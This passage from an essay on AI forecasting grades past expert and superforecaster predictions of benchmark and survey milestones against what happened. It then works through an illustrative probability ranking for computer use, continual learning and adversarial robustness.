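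The organisers have since graded that tournament against real outcomes. In total, 169 experts and superforecasters took part, and 38 of the 172 questions have now come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
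|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (long texts) score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. Both were least surprised by the result on the reading test and most surprised by the result on the Olympiad, which requires written proofs.

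By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the actual amount, and experts expected even more. Someone who used the participants' forecasts to rank technologies by how fast they would advance would have overrated carbon capture and underrated language models.

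Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have been a very poor forecast for AI benchmarks, but most of the questions were about other topics.

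AI also seems harder to forecast than other subjects. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The analysis compared the crowd's forecasts with a formula that uses only how often something has happened before. The crowd beat the formula, but its advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large as on all questions. The AI questions may just have been harder.

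### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts have been closer, at least for mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the score on OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, where the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. They also underestimated the score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by 20 percentage points.

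*Hurtling through 2026* grades one person's forecasts from January 2026. A modest target was for AI to solve the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, since every model had failed on the hardest one in 2025. In July, several AI systems got a perfect score. A more ambitious target was for AI to make an original text adventure from a one-paragraph request, with ten hours of play as good as an acclaimed human-made game. No system had managed this. The contrast fits Wei's argument about easy checking, although a ten-hour game is also far more work than an exam answer.

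The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions didn't include probabilities. It would be impressive if the predicted events had seemed unlikely, but poor if they had seemed nearly certain.

### Surveys of AI researchers

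The longest record of expert opinion comes from the surveys that Katja Grace began in 2016. In the first, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. She repeated the questions in 2022, and Alexander graded both sets of answers after the release of ChatGPT. He warns that it is often a matter of opinion when AI first achieved something.

| Task | Predicted in 2016 | Predicted in 2022 | Achieved, according to Alexander |
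|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
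| Beat the best humans at the video game StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The dates experts predicted in 2016 look accurate on average. AI achieved six tasks earlier than predicted and six later, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range that the experts had been 90% sure of.

The predicted order was much less useful. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to manage 11 of the 32 tasks by 2023, and by Alexander's grading it managed five of these (45%). It had also managed six of the 21 tasks they expected later (29%). The difference is in the right direction, but with so few tasks it could easily be due to luck.

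In the 2022 survey, researchers predicted both the dates and the order of AI achievements poorly. Nine tasks came earlier than predicted and none later. AI had already achieved some of these when the researchers answered. For example, they expected poker to take five years, although an AI system had beaten top players in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, achieved five more tasks that they had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method.

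He suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard task, whatever the current date. The median shift in predicted dates between 2016 and 2022 was three years. It would have been zero if respondents had kept the same dates, and six years if they had kept the same distance from the present. An expert who always answers "in about six years" will be right only if the task happens to be six years away at the time.

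Another explanation is inherited progress. The survey presented the tasks separately, but one general model achieved five of them at the same time. Writing essays, answering factual questions and giving explanations had little in common as research projects in 2016, but they all depended on language. A forecaster who noticed this could have predicted that they would be achieved together, even without knowing when.

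The ranking may also be unfair to neglected tasks. Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible when one of the best-equipped laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to, but Alexander could grade only what somebody had done. A leading company might have been able to beat Angry Birds in 2022 if it had tried. In that case, the experts overestimated how much attention the game would get rather than how easy it was to play well.

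### Changes since 2016

The largest forecast revisions were in mathematics. In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, the latest date for any of the 32 tasks. In the 2022 survey, the predicted date was 2037. If OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 counts, the first forecast was 40 years too late and the second was 11 years too late.

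In the 2023 survey, respondents still expected such theorems to take 22 years and a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take 27. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, which put wiring ahead of research mathematics. Compared with the previous year, the expected dates for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks were earlier and 11 were later, and the average date was only one year earlier. ChatGPT had changed researchers' views of some tasks much more than others.

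*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) had already found signs of such changes in a 2019 survey. The forecast date for AI to write a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, perhaps because of the language models of 2018. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, which makes comparisons harder. Forecast dates also depend on the method of averaging. Alexander gives 2046 as the 2016 forecast for the novel milestone, while Zhang's paper gives 2059.

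AI Impacts published the newest survey round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 1,580 researchers put the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people at 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Experts now expect faster progress overall, but these dates don't show which problems they expect to progress fastest. The answer also depends heavily on the wording. Researchers gave 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

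Experts can also disagree strongly in ways an average doesn't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026 review) reports a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. Ranking problems by expert opinion works better with this spread as well as the median, because two problems with the same median can have very different chances of an early solution.

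### Prediction by machine

Language models can learn to predict the results of AI experiments, at least when choosing between two methods for the same problem. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, along with their benchmark results. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had scored better, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended.

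The system chose correctly 77% of the time. On pairs of ideas from language research it got 64.4% right, while human experts got 48.9%, about the same as chance (50%). Strong models without this training also did no better than chance. On unpublished ideas, the trained system was right 63.6% of the time.

This could speed up research, but a forecaster can't use it to tell whether robotics will progress faster than mathematics. To train a similar system to rank problems, researchers would need thousands of pairs of problems whose measured rates of progress can be compared. METR's nine benchmarks give only 36 pairs, and these overlap because each benchmark appears in eight of them.

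Other systems forecast how much attention whole topics will get, rather than how fast they will progress. Krenn and colleagues (2023) built a network of over 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 AI papers, linking two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both in its title or abstract. They compared ten methods of predicting which unlinked concepts researchers would later combine. The most accurate methods used carefully chosen statistics about the network, such as how many neighbours two concepts share, instead of patterns learned by a neural network.

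Gu and Krenn later used a similar approach to predict which new combinations of topics would attract many citations. They report an AUC above 0.9 for most of their experiments. This means that, given one combination that became highly cited and one that did not, the system scores the first higher more than 90% of the time.

A system with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible combinations will become important, and a system flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It will flag 800 important combinations and 99,900 others, so fewer than one in 100 of its suggestions will be right.

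Even a perfect forecast of citations would predict only how popular a problem becomes. It might have correctly predicted the growth in papers on adversarial inputs, but it would have been wrong to read that as a forecast of progress. Citation forecasts could still be useful for estimating future effort, which could be combined with separate estimates of difficulty.

### A worked ranking of three problems

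The following ranking illustrates how to combine the different kinds of evidence. The percentages are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

The three problems are computer use, continual learning and adversarial robustness. To compare their rates of progress, we need the same target for each. The target is that the best published odds of success on a fixed test at least triple between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027. For example, a score of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would have to reach 75% (3 to 1). The forecaster has to name the tests before the year begins.

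**Computer use.** OSWorld leaves too little room for improvement, since the best score was already 72.6% at the end of 2025. A better test would be a fixed set of longer tasks on which the best agent starts between 20% and 60%. METR found that horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for software, which suggests a doubling time of around four months. If each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, three doublings in a year multiply the odds by six. The target needs only 1.8 doublings, so the trend could slow to one doubling every six and a half months and still meet it. However, the gain per doubling is uncertain. If it is 0.3, three doublings multiply the odds by only 2.5, which is too little to meet the target. A starting probability of 80% for meeting the target allows for this.

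One possible test of **continual learning** is how much of its old question-answering score a language model keeps after learning new facts. In the 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues, it kept 89%. Tripling the odds would mean keeping 96% while learning the new facts equally well. There is no series of yearly results to extrapolate. Their method did much better than ordinary training, so large steps are possible, but decades of work on forgetting have produced no general solution. A starting probability of 35% for reaching 96% seems reasonable.

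**Adversarial robustness.** The test, taken from Steinhardt's forecasts, measures accuracy on slightly altered CIFAR-10 images. Tripling the odds of a correct answer would mean rising from the June 2022 accuracy of 66.6% to 86%, or from a record of 75% to 90%, which is Steinhardt's rough figure for expert performance. Forecasters in 2021 predicted a rise to only 70.4%, and even that was too optimistic. The starting probability is therefore 5%.

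The next step is to adjust the odds for each of the other factors. A trend already reflects past effort and past improvements in general models, so the forecaster should count only changes from the earlier pattern to avoid counting the same advantage twice.

| Factor | Computer use | Continual learning | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 4.0 (80%) | 0.54 (35%) | 0.053 (5%) |
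| Growth in effort | × 1.0; rapid growth is already in the trend | × 1.3; attention has risen since 2025 | × 1.0; new work mostly concerns language models, not images |
| Prerequisites | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| Verifiability | × 1.3; automatic judges have improved | × 1.3; AI agents can now search for methods that a program scores | × 1.3; the same, if the attacks in the test are strong enough |
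| General capability | × 1.0; already in the trend | × 1.0; link unclear | × 1.0; little link to image classifiers built for this test |
| Final odds | 5.2 | 0.91 | 0.068 |
| Final probability | 84% | 48% | 6% |

Prerequisites don't change the probabilities here because no obviously missing dataset or type of hardware is about to arrive. If one were, it could matter more than all the other adjustments. The adjustments don't change the order set by the starting probabilities, and the starting probability for continual learning is the least certain of the three.

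The forecast for continual learning is also much higher than it would be for the problem as a whole, because a model could pass this test by remembering facts that researchers feed it in an orderly way and still be unable to learn a job over several months. The robustness target, by contrast, could miss real progress, because a defence might make AI agents much safer against malicious web pages without improving the recognition of altered images at all.

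If the three probabilities are right, the average Brier score should be about 0.15. Three outcomes can't show whether they were right, because an event correctly given a 6% chance still happens about once in 17 attempts. Testing the method would take dozens of problems, with the tests, targets and adjustments fixed in advance.
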